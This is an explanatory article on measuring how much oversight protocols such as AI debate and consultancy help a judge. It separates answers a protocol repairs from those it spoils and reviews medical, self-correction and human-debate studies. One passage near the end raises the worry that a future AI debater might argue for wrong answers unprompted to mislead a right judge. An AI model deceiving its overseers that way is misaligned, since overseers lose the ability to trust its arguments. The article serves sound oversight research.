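# Measuring what an oversight protocol gains on questions the judge gets wrong alone and loses on questions it gets right alone

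## Four possible outcomes for each question, and what the average leaves out

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which AI systems give a judge arguments, advice or criticism before the judge answers a question. The judge is the person, or the AI model standing in for a person, whose final answer the experimenters score. Researchers study these protocols because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who cannot check a piece of work directly might still reach the right verdict if the protocol raises the right considerations.

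The two best-known protocols are debate and consultancy. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge decides. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer. Most experiments assign that system the wrong answer half the time, so a judge cannot do well simply by agreeing with it.

Whether a protocol helps depends on what the judge would have done without it, so experimenters also collect the judge's unaided answer to each question, given with no protocol. They usually publish two averages, for instance 80% correct unaided and 82% correct after a debate. The two-point gain is the share of answers that the protocol changed from wrong to right, minus the share it changed from right to wrong. Both shares could be large, though most readers will conclude from the averages only that debate helped a little.

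### The two-by-two table

On each question, the judge is either right or wrong alone and either right or wrong with the protocol, which gives four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, the judge answers 160 correctly alone. With the protocol, the judge gets 24 of those 160 wrong and 28 of the other 40 right.

| | Right with the protocol | Wrong with the protocol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
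| Right unaided (known items) | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Wrong unaided (unknown items) | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

A known item is a question the judge answers correctly unaided, and an unknown item is one it answers incorrectly unaided. These labels are based on observed answers, and a judge who guesses between two options will be right about half the time, so the known items in the top row include some lucky guesses. Random variation in a judge's answers can distort both rows.

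The loss rate is the share of known items that the judge gets wrong with the protocol, here 24 out of 160, or 15%. The gain rate is the share of unknown items that the judge gets right with the protocol, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. Churn is the share of all items whose correctness changed in either direction, here 52 out of 200, or 26%. Average accuracy rose by only two points because the 24 losses offset most of the 28 gains.

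The link between the rates and the average takes two lines of algebra. Write *a* for unaided accuracy, which is the same thing as the share of known items. With the protocol, the judge keeps the part of *a* that it does not lose and adds the part of the remainder that it gains:

accuracy with the protocol = *a* × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − *a*) × gain rate

Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves the net change:

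net change = (1 − *a*) × gain rate − *a* × loss rate

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.14 − 0.12, which is the same 2 points as before. The gain rate of 70% is much higher than the loss rate of 15%, but the protocol gains 28 questions and loses 24, because the loss rate applies to four times as many questions.

Other tables could have produced the same two averages. A protocol that corrected 4 of the judge's wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones would also have raised the judge's accuracy from 80% to 82%. Unlike the protocol in this table, it would have changed very few answers and done no harm.

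### The break-even share

The gain rate can only act on questions that the judge gets wrong alone, and the loss rate can only act on questions that it gets right. As unaided accuracy rises, the first pool shrinks and the second grows. At some point gains and losses cancel, and that point follows from setting the net change to zero:

(1 − *a*) × gain rate = *a* × loss rate

*a* = gain rate ÷ (gain rate + loss rate)

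This value of *a* is the break-even share. In the example it is 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or about 82%. The judge started at 80%, just below it, which is why it came out slightly ahead. The same algebra gives a second form of the identity that is often handier:

net change = (gain rate + loss rate) × (break-even share − *a*)

With these rates, every extra point of unaided accuracy takes 0.85 of a point off the net change. Here are four judges who differ only in how much they know, all with a loss rate of 15% and a gain rate of 70%:

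| Known items out of 200 | Spoiled | Repaired | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with the protocol | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 70 | 50% | 77.5% | +27.5 |
| 120 | 18 | 56 | 60% | 79% | +19 |
| 160 | 24 | 28 | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| 180 | 27 | 14 | 90% | 83.5% | −6.5 |

The protocol's effect on a known item is the same in all four rows, and so is its effect on an unknown item. The last column alone makes the protocol look very successful in the first row and harmful in the last because the judges differ in how much they know. The best-informed judge has the most right answers exposed to a 15% risk and the fewest wrong ones to correct.

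That table holds the two rates fixed, but in practice they will vary between judges. The questions a strong judge still gets wrong are probably harder than those a weak judge gets wrong, so the strong judge's gain rate may well be lower. A strong judge may also be less likely to abandon a right answer, which would lower its loss rate. The break-even share therefore describes one judge on one set of questions under one protocol. It is useful for explaining a result but much less reliable for predicting a different judge's result.

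It also cannot replace the two rates, since it depends only on their ratio. Rates of 14% and 3% give the same 82% as rates of 70% and 15%, but with the first pair a fifth as many answers change.

### Physicians and diagnostic software

Medical researchers counted changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong long before anyone ran debates between AI systems. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, at three academic medical centres. They recruited 216 participants, split evenly between faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, and lost one participant's data. Each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, first without a program and then with one, and listed possible diagnoses in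 order each time. A case counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list.

The correct diagnosis was on the list in 764 cases (39.5%) before consultation and in 879 (45.4%) after it, a net gain of 115 cases, or 5.9% of the total. Friedman and colleagues broke this down into 232 "positive consultations", in which the correct diagnosis appeared only after the participant used the software, and 117 "negative consultations", in which it was on the list before but not afterwards.

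Those counts are enough to rebuild the whole table. With 215 participants and 9 cases each, there were 1,935 cases, of which 1,171 began without the right diagnosis. The loss rate was therefore 117 out of 764, about 15%, and the gain rate was 232 out of 1,171, about 20%. The break-even share is about 56%. These physicians gained because the cases were hard enough that they started with the right diagnosis in well under 56% of them. At the same two rates, a group that already had the right diagnosis in 70% of cases would have lost accuracy by consulting the software.

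Friedman and colleagues also found a larger benefit for students than for residents and faculty, and they suggested an educational role for the programs. They may be right, but if the students started with fewer correct diagnoses, as one would expect, then by the identity their net gain would be larger even if the software changed wrong answers to right, and right answers to wrong, at the same rates in every group. The study had no control group that looked at each case a second time without software, so the counts in both directions include any changes a second look alone would have produced.

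The measured repairs and losses also depend on what counts as an answer. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* evaluated ISABEL, another diagnostic program, on 751 case episodes. In 94 of them (12.5%), the user added at least one clinically important diagnosis after consulting the program, and no user deleted a clinically significant one. On diagnoses alone, the program looks free of losses. But when users revised the tests they planned to order, they added important tests in 70 episodes and dropped important ones in 44. A plausible explanation is that users can add a diagnosis to a list of possibilities without removing another, whereas a plan for tests forces them to choose. A judge in a debate usually has to give one final answer, so every repair or loss involves replacing one answer with another.

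### Language models that revise their own answers

The same split reached AI research through self-correction, in which a language model answers a question and then may revise its answer without outside help. Self-correction has no adviser or opponent, so it is at most a degenerate oversight protocol, but its results can be counted in the same way. Some research groups had reported that revision improved accuracy, and others that it reduced accuracy. In response, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separated the ability to keep right answers from the ability to correct wrong ones.

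Their "confidence level" is the probability that a right first answer is still right after revision, which is one minus the loss rate. Their "critique score" is the probability that a wrong first answer is right after revision, which is the gain rate. They prove that accuracy after revision is the average of these two, weighted by the shares of right and wrong first answers. This is the identity derived above, with probabilities in place of counts.

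On a multiple-choice question, Yang and colleagues use probabilities instead of recording one answer before and one after. They take the probability that the model assigns to each option, then feed each option back to the model as its supposed first answer and measure how likely it is to choose the correct one. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time therefore counts as 60% known, which is fairer than classifying it as known or unknown from one sampled answer.

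They ran this on eleven models. The four below come from their results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the revision prompt just asked the question again. The loss rates are 100 minus their confidence levels, and the last three columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss rate | Gain rate | Points lost | Points gained | Break-even share |
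|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 82.3% | 11.6% | 49.6% | 9.8 | 7.8 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.3% | 65.6% | 10.4% | 20.5% | 6.8 | 7.1 | 66% |
| GLM4-9B | 63.5% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 32.1% | 10.6 | 11.7 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 65.3% | 66.3% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 71% |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired about half of its wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired about a fifth. Their loss rates were close, but only GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell, by two points, because it started at 84%, above its break-even share of 81%. Ranking the two by net change would make the weaker model look like the better self-corrector, even though it repaired a smaller share of its mistakes.

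The average also hides how many answers change. GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-67B start within two points of each other, and each gains about one point. But a second look changes the correctness of about 22% of GLM4-9B's answers and about 8% of DeepSeek-67B's.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a single number for comparing models, the "relative self-correction score". It places the final accuracy on a scale between a lower and an upper bound, both calculated from the starting accuracy, to correct for strong models having less room to improve. But the score uses only the two accuracies, so, like the average, it doesn't separate gains from losses. GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-67B both score 0.52 on MMLU.

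Changing the wording of the prompt moved both rates in the same direction. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, asking the question again gave a loss rate of 5.1% and a gain rate of 13.1%. A prompt that told the model to look for errors doubled the gain rate to 26.0% but raised the loss rate to 28.9%. Because the model started at 62.2% accuracy, those rates lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. A prompt that stressed confidence cut the loss rate to 1.0% and the gain rate to 2.0%, so accuracy barely changed. Across the prompts and worked examples they tried, Yang and colleagues found it hard to improve both rates at once without further training.

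Any two-by-two table of this kind puts all answers that stay wrong in the bottom-right cell, whether the model tends not to change its answers or the question is too hard for it. A low gain rate is thus weak evidence of a bad procedure when the questions are very hard.

### Where repeated rounds lead

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a model revises its answer repeatedly. It applies the identity once per round and assumes that the gain and loss rates stay constant. Each round then multiplies the distance between current accuracy and a fixed limit by one minus the sum of the two rates. The paper gives the limit as CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS), where CS is the critique score and CL the confidence level. In terms of gain and loss rates, the limit is gain rate ÷ (loss rate + gain rate), which is the break-even share.

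Accuracy can only settle at the break-even share, which is defined as the point where another round repairs exactly as many answers as it spoils. In the constructed example, the gap between accuracy and that share shrinks each round to 0.15 (1 − 0.85) of its previous size, so accuracy converges quickly. A judge that starts at 80% reaches 82% after one round and 82.3% after two, and then barely changes. One that starts at 95% drops to about 84% in the first round and keeps falling towards the same limit of 82.35%.

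Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is true only when a model's accuracy starts below it. They also show accuracy falling from above the limit. When Llama3-8B-Instruct was prompted with "Are you sure?" on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy declined towards the limit round by round.

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds, and five-round accuracy curves on several models and datasets followed the predicted ones closely. In another test, the experimenters set the model's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%, and it reached the same final accuracy each time. This is good evidence that the rates are constant when one model revises its own answers, but weaker evidence that they are constant across judges of different ability, because of how the starting accuracy was set. On GSM8k-style tasks, the experimenters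 picked questions at random to start with a right answer and planted wrong answers on the rest. The extra questions that a more knowledgeable judge gets right are the easier ones, so the questions it still gets wrong are a harder set than a weaker judge's.

### Errors that leaving the judge alone would have avoided

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that contain a practical impossibility hidden behind distracting numbers, then tested prompts meant to help language models notice it. In an appendix, they give a one-line proof that the change in the success rate equals the share of all items that a prompt rescues minus the share that regress. Each item contributes plus one, minus one or zero, and the average of these values is the net change. The net gain can therefore never exceed the rescued share, and it equals that share only if no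 item regresses.

Retesting only the questions a model got wrong can reveal rescues but not regressions. In one part of their study, Wu and colleagues took the cases in which a model had noticed the impossibility but gone along with the request anyway, and asked again under three different prompts. Two of the prompts corrected more than 90% of those cases for all four models tested. For one model, GLM-5.1, such cases made up 44% of the whole question set, so the corrections amount to roughly 40 percentage points. Questions the model had already handled correctly were not retested, so the experiment could not detect any that it would now get wrong. Wu and colleagues note in the appendix that changes among the other items can also affect the overall rate.

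Regressions deserve a separate count because they are errors that the protocol causes. In the constructed example, the judge ends with 36 wrong answers. It would have got 12 of them wrong without the protocol, and the other 24, two thirds of the total, are regressions. If the protocol had been applied only to the questions the judge gets wrong alone, the judge would have finished with 188 right answers out of 200, or 94%, instead of 82%. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which questions those are. The judge's own confidence might serve as a rough substitute, and the most it could gain in this example is the 12-point difference.

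Splitting the net change into gains and losses adds nothing if the only decision is whether to use the protocol on every question or on none, all errors are equally bad, and the judge and the questions will stay as they were in the experiment. These conditions are narrow for work meant to learn about judges and AI systems other than the ones in the experiment.

Oversight research has a reason to look beyond the average that the medical studies did not have. Diagnostic software gives wrong advice by mistake, but a debater or consultant may argue for the wrong answer because the experimenters told it to, and researchers worry that a future system might do so without being told. When such a system persuades a judge who was right alone to switch to the wrong answer, the question counts in the top-right cell of the table. If only the average is reported, an experiment with many of these cases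 can still show an improvement.

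## How often a judge changes its answer with no protocol at all

A judge who faces the same question twice will sometimes give two different answers, because AI models usually pick their words partly at random, and people guess or change their minds. Sorting questions into known and unknown items ignores this, since it assumes that one unaided answer shows what the judge knows. If a judge was right the first time by luck, its second answer may well be wrong. If a debate took place between the two answers, the question counts as a loss even though the debate did not cause the change. Likewise, a lucky second answer after a wrong first one counts as a gain. The main objection to splitting the net change into gains and losses is that a protocol with no effect at all could still show a large loss rate and a large gain rate.

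### A protocol that does nothing

Suppose the judge answers a given question correctly with probability *p* on every attempt, independently of earlier attempts. It answers once unaided and once with a protocol that has no effect. A false loss is a right answer followed by a wrong one, which has probability *p* × (1 − *p*). A false gain is a wrong answer followed by a right one, which has the same probability. The two cancel on average, so randomness in the judge's answers adds noise to the net change without biasing it, but it inflates both the measured gain and the measured loss.

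The product is zero for questions the judge always gets right or always gets wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when the judge is tossing a coin. Here is a judge with 100 questions, 60 of them easy for it and 40 of them coin tosses:

| Chance of a right answer | Questions | Right unaided | False losses | False gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 57 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 12.85 | 12.85 |

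The useless protocol has a loss rate of 12.85 out of 77, about 17%, and a gain rate of 12.85 out of 23, about 56%. Taken literally, these rates would mean that the protocol corrects more than half of the judge's wrong answers and reverses about a sixth of the right ones.

The size of this effect depends on both the judge's unaided accuracy, *a*, and how much *p* varies between questions. Averaged over all questions, *p* × (1 − *p*) equals *a* × (1 − *a*) minus the variance of *p*. If a judge scores 80% on 200 questions by always getting the same 160 right, there are no false changes. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each question right, we should expect 32 false losses and 32 false gains. The 24 losses and 28 gains in the 200-question example are both between 0 and 32, so we can't rule out from its table that the protocol did nothing.

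Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A measurement that was high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes the same effect in students who score high on a midterm partly by luck and tend to score lower on the final, with no assistance on either exam.

*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives a general rule for the size of regression to the mean. Let *R* be the measurement's repeatability, the share of the variance in first scores that reflects real differences. If the treatment has no effect, the expected slope of the change against the first score is *R* − 1. When answers are either right or wrong, that slope is minus the sum of the loss rate and the gain rate. A protocol with no effect therefore has an expected loss rate of (1 − *a*) × (1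 − *R*) and an expected gain rate of *a* × (1 − *R*), which add up to 1 − *R*. In the 100-question example, *R* is about 0.27, so the two rates add up to about 73%.

### Lucky guesses between two options

Debate experiments usually offer the judge two answers, which makes lucky guesses common. The usual correction assumes that the judge knows a share *k* of the answers and tosses a coin on the rest:

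*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1

If a judge either knows the answer to a two-option question or guesses at random, a judge who gets 80 out of 100 right would know 60 and guess the other 20 correctly. A quarter of its "known items" would then be lucky guesses. On a second attempt, about 10 of those 20 would turn wrong, a false loss rate of 12.5% (10 of 80), and about 10 of the 20 wrong answers would turn right, a false gain rate of 50%. Under this model the false gain rate is 50% at every level of accuracy, so a measured gain rate near 50% on two-option questions is weak evidence that a protocol helps.

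The estimate relies on strong assumptions: that the judge either knows an answer for certain or has no idea, that it guesses evenly between the options when it has no idea, and that it never firmly believes a wrong answer. Firm belief in wrong answers distorts the estimate much more than partial knowledge, which may have a fairly small effect (for the 100-question judge above, the formula gives 54% known, while the judge nearly always gets 60 of the questions right).

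*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, in an experiment designed so that about half of the judges would start from a mistaken general belief. Before the debates, people chose the right statement 41.3% of the time, for which the formula puts the share truly known at −17%, an impossible result. The problem is harder to spot for the people who went on to question a single adviser. They began at 51.25%, for which the formula gives a plausible 2.5%, but a score near 50% could also mean that half of the judges held the right belief and half the wrong one.

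### Fifty runs of every question

Such assumptions are less necessary with AI models, because experimenters can ask a model the same question afresh as many times as their budget allows. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) did this to study upgrades from one model to its successor. The same counting works for an oversight protocol if the old model stands for the unaided judge and the new model for the judge with the protocol.

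Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered the same 900 questions 50 times. The questions were 500 tests of graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of following instructions. Comparing each pair of models on every question gave 2,700 comparisons. A difference in success rate counted as a reliable change only if it was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

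Xu and Wu then tested how often their procedure would count questions as changed by chance. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50 and classified the question again, repeating this 1,000 times. For every benchmark and pair of models, at least 95% of the repetitions had no questions that counted as changed.

With the real labels, 457 comparisons showed a reliable change, 255 for the better and 202 for the worse, so random answers can't explain all of the split. For example, moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol lowered accuracy on the instruction tests by 3.9 points overall, with accuracy reliably improving on 6.7% of the questions and reliably getting worse on 13.3%.

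In an appendix, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question, to see what an ordinary single-run comparison would have found:

| Result from 50 runs | Single run: wrong to right | Single run: right to wrong | Single run: no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 120 | 8 | 127 | 255 |
| Reliably worse | 10 | 87 | 105 | 202 |
| Practically the same | 25 | 26 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
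| Inconclusive | 66 | 54 | 255 | 375 |
| Total | 221 | 175 | 2,304 | 2,700 |

The single runs produced 396 changes, close to the 457 reliable ones, but only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction. Another 18 went in the opposite direction from a reliable change, 51 fell on questions where the two models performed practically the same, and 120 fell on questions that remained unresolved even after 50 runs. The single runs missed 232 of the 457 reliable changes. So single runs show false changes, as the objection predicts, but they also miss real ones. For example, a question whose success rate rises from 40% to 70% will often give the same result when each model answers it once.

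These shares would probably be lower on many other question sets, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks for having many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They screened out MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge, because only 2 of the 30 questions they sampled from it were of this kind.

### Regression toward the middle

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of smaller models, found roughly the pattern that regression to the mean would produce. It compared Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with its successor, Qwen 3, running each model ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A question counted as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least about twice the standard error. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions reliably better and 254 reliably worse.

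Whether Llama 3's accuracy on a question rose or fell depended heavily on its initial accuracy. Of the 454 questions it initially got right at most 20% of the time, accuracy rose on 163 and fell on none. Of the 187 it initially got right at least 80% of the time, accuracy fell on 105 and rose on none.

Cacioli accepts that part of this is regression to the mean, but argues that regression would affect all subjects alike, whereas the changes differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law and better in the other three. The argument is good but not conclusive, because models start from different accuracies in different subjects and regression depends on the starting accuracy. The size of the changes is stronger evidence. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median shift was 90 percentage points, which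 luck in ten runs cannot produce.

Some of the lopsidedness also comes from how Cacioli selected the questions. Cacioli dropped questions that both models in a pair always got right or always got wrong, so a question the older model never got right stayed in only if the newer model got it right at least once.

Cacioli also compared the Llama models on single runs with the randomness switched off, as many evaluations do. Of the 329 questions that changed in the single runs, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. Of the 425 reliable changes, the single runs missed 179 (42%). These percentages are approximate, because the paper gives two different totals for this pair's reliable changes, about 426 and 591. Switching off the randomness makes a judge repeat its answer, but that answer can still be right by luck.

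Repeated runs can also show that chance explains little of a pattern. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, found that AI forecasters with worse starting forecasts improved more when they received evidence. This looks like regression to the mean, but they had sampled every forecast three times, and measurement error made up only about 4% of the variance in the starting scores. They attribute the pattern mainly to the starting score appearing on both sides of the comparison.

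### Labelling with one run and measuring with another

The simplest repair needs three runs of every question, two unaided and one with the protocol:

1. Use the first unaided run only to label each question as known or unknown.
2. Within each group, find the judge's accuracy in the second unaided run.
3. Compare that with its accuracy under the protocol in the same group.

Luck in the first run now affects both sides of the comparison equally. In the 100-question example, the judge gets 12.85 of the 77 known items wrong both in the second unaided run and with the useless protocol, so the difference is zero.

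Using the same runs to select cases and to measure their losses can greatly exaggerate the losses. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions for a task. The benchmark has at most three runs per condition. Where an agent had scored at least 80% without skills, adding them appeared to lower its score by 16.1 points. On runs that Zhang and Long had kept aside, the drop was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. In cases selected because skills appeared to do harm, the loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the held-out runs (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8), so some of it remained.

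The same check lowers estimates of what a judge could gain by using a protocol only where it helps. Zhang and Long tried a rule that kept whichever condition had scored higher on each task. It appeared to beat always using skills by 5.2 points. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule appeared to gain 9.7 points. On fresh runs, it lost 1.6 points. In the 100-question example, keeping the better of two answers would appear to raise the judge's accuracy from 77% to about 90%, even with a protocol that does nothing. In the 200-question example, the estimate that the judge could reach 94% by using the protocol only on unknown items may be too high for the same reason.

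### Subtracting the changes between unaided runs

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often irrelevant cues, such as a fake citation, change an AI judge's verdict on which of two answers is better. They also sent each original prompt twice, and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with a cue. With repetition alone, five language models from 2026 changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions.

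Their correction, which subtracts the rate of chance reversals, can understate a cue's effect. Suppose the cue reverses a verdict with probability *q* and chance independently reverses it with probability *r*. When there are only two possible answers, a verdict reversed by both is unchanged. The observed share of changes is therefore *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*, and subtracting *r* leaves *q*(1 − 2*r*). If *q* is 20% and *r* is 10%, 26% of verdicts change and the corrected figure is 16%, not 20%. Lukassen and colleagues show that the correction never overstates the effect, provided that chance changes verdicts as often with the cue as without it.

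A protocol that works will often break that condition, because it makes the judge surer of its answers. Suppose a protocol raises the 40 coin-toss questions in the 100-question example from 50% to 80%, and lowers the 60 easy ones from 95% to 90%. It truly gains 12 questions and loses 3. Here is what each method of counting would report on average:

| Method | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
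| One unaided run against one run with the protocol | 18.7 | 9.7 | +9 |
| The same, minus the changes between two unaided runs | 5.85 | −3.15 | +9 |
| Success rates over many runs of each question | 12 | 3 | +9 |

The first row triples the losses. The second makes them negative, because 20 of the 77 "known" items are lucky guesses, and the protocol's help on those outweighs its harm on the easy questions. Labelling with a fresh run gives the same numbers as the second row, because it makes the same subtraction within each group. More labelling runs solve most of this. If a question counts as known only when the judge gets it right in all five unaided runs, about 48 questions qualify, only about one of them through lucky guessing, and the measured loss from the protocol is about 4%.

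Zhang and Long calculate that random variation would have produced about 328 losses among 1,421 pairs of agent and task if skills had no effect, but they observed 169. They warn that this does not prove skills do no harm, since many helpful skills and a few harmful ones would also give a total below 328.

Repeating the same prompt may also set the baseline too low, because a protocol adds text to the prompt, and added text can change an answer whatever it contains. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions and ran each question 20 times in each condition. They estimated the noise from the unaided runs alone and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, but its success rate on individual questions moved by an average of 2.4 points, up on some and down on others.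 The average per-question change for Mistral Large 3 was 8.3 points. To attribute a change to a debate's arguments and not just its length, an experimenter would need a control with an irrelevant transcript.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options changed commercial models' answers about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order, except in one model.

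### Testing each question many times

Identifying which questions a protocol helped and which it harmed requires many runs of each question, both with and without the protocol. For a question with a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 22 percentage points with ten runs per condition and 10 points with fifty. That is why Xu and Wu still had 375 inconclusive comparisons. Estimating averages over groups of questions takes far fewer runs, so an experimenter with a small budget can test whether the protocol harms well-known questions as a group, but not whether it harms any particular one.

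Running each condition twice is enough to remove many false changes. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, calls a change stable only if both runs agree within each condition and differ between conditions. If this rule is applied to right and wrong answers, the probability of counting a false loss is *p*² × (1 − *p*)². In the 100-question example, the useless protocol would then produce about 2.6 false losses instead of 12.85. The rule also discards many real changes, so it is better for finding clear cases than for estimating the loss rate.

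### People who remember their first answer

None of this carries over directly to human judges. A person who answers the same question twice in an hour will probably remember the first answer and may stick to it, so a lucky guess stays right. Over longer gaps, people's answers vary a good deal. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 participants answered 49 questionnaire items twice, about four weeks apart. After removing each item's average, the correlation between the two answers was 0.61. Under the paper's model, this implies that nearly 40% of the variation between people on an item was not stable. The items were not two-option questions with a right answer, so these results don't give a false loss rate for debates.

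Carro and colleagues had each judge choose a statement, read a debate and choose again, instead of using a separate baseline condition. This links every change to a particular judge, but some judges might have switched after a second look even without a debate.

A control group can measure how often judges change their answers without a protocol. The experimenter randomly assigns judges to two groups, and everyone gives a first answer. One group then goes through the protocol while the other spends the same time on the question without help, and everyone answers again. The control group's loss and gain rates measure the changes due to memory, reconsideration and guessing, so the experimenter subtracts them from the protocol group's rates. The physicians who consulted diagnostic software had a loss rate of about 15% and a gain rate of about 20%. If colleagues who reconsidered their cases without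 the software had shown rates of 5% and 12%, the software would account for 10 percentage points of the loss rate and 8 of the gain rate.

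## Human judges who read a debate or question a single adviser

In two experiments on debate and consultancy, human judges answered each question before and after the protocol. Carro and colleagues used questions on technologies that most people know little about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used questions on COVID-19. Neither experiment had a control group that answered twice without help, but both papers give enough percentages to recover the counts of gains and losses.

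### One question per judge

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes, and wrote ten subtopics for each. Each of the 100 subtopics has a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. One true statement is that in 2022 the Frontier supercomputer became the first public exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second. The matching false statement is that it became the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. The false statements fit a false general belief, here that nobody has built an exascale machine yet. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no outside experts checked them.

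The researchers recruited about 690 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 507 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person judged one subtopic. They first chose between the true and the false general belief, which sorted them into "grounded" and "erroneous" judges. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before the debate or consultancy and once after.

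Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The debate judges read a finished transcript in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, while the consultancy judges questioned the consultant live over three rounds. The two protocols therefore differ both in the number of advisers and in whether the judge can ask questions.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

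| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Loss rate | Gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 4 | 19 | 53 | 10.5% | 35.2% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 18 | 16 | 39 | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The counts are small, so the rates are imprecise. For debate, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are 4% to 24% for the loss rate and 24% to 49% for the gain rate. For consultancy, they are 30% to 59% for the loss rate and 27% to 57% for the gain rate. The loss rate is 33 points higher for consultancy than for debate, with an interval of roughly 14 to 50 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The gain rates are too close to tell whether they differ.

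Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy by 16.3 points (p = .028 after correcting for multiple tests) and that consultancy made no significant difference (−2.5 points, p = 1.0). They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of gains with the number of losses. There were 19 gains and 4 losses with debate, and 16 gains and 18 losses with consultancy. The test doesn't measure how many answers changed, so the consultancy result is no evidence that the consultant left judges' answers alone. Of the 80 judges, 34 changed their answer.

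### The same debate format in two more groups

Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate and answered again, before going on to discuss the question with other people or with AI models. Their answers just after the debate are extra data on the same protocol:

| What followed the debate | Judges | Right before | Lost | Gained | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
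| Nothing | 92 | 38 (41%) | 4 | 19 | 10.5% | 35.2% | +16.3 |
| Discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52%) | 7 | 21 | 10.6% | 34.4% | +11.0 |
| Discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 (50%) | 14 | 18 | 26.4% | 34.6% | +3.8 |

The gain rate was about 35% in all three groups. The 92 judges and the 127 judges also had nearly the same loss rate, so the difference between +16.3 and +11.0 comes almost entirely from the 92 judges starting with fewer right answers. The last group did worse because it lost more right answers. The debate format doesn't explain those extra losses, since the discussion hadn't started yet. They could be due to chance or to a difference in the participants, who earned less per hour than those in the other groups.

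Across all 324 judges, the loss rate was 16% (interval 11% to 22%), the gain rate was 35% (28% to 42%) and the net change was about 10 points. These are better estimates of the effect of reading a debate than the 16-point headline figure, because that figure comes from the group with the lowest starting accuracy.

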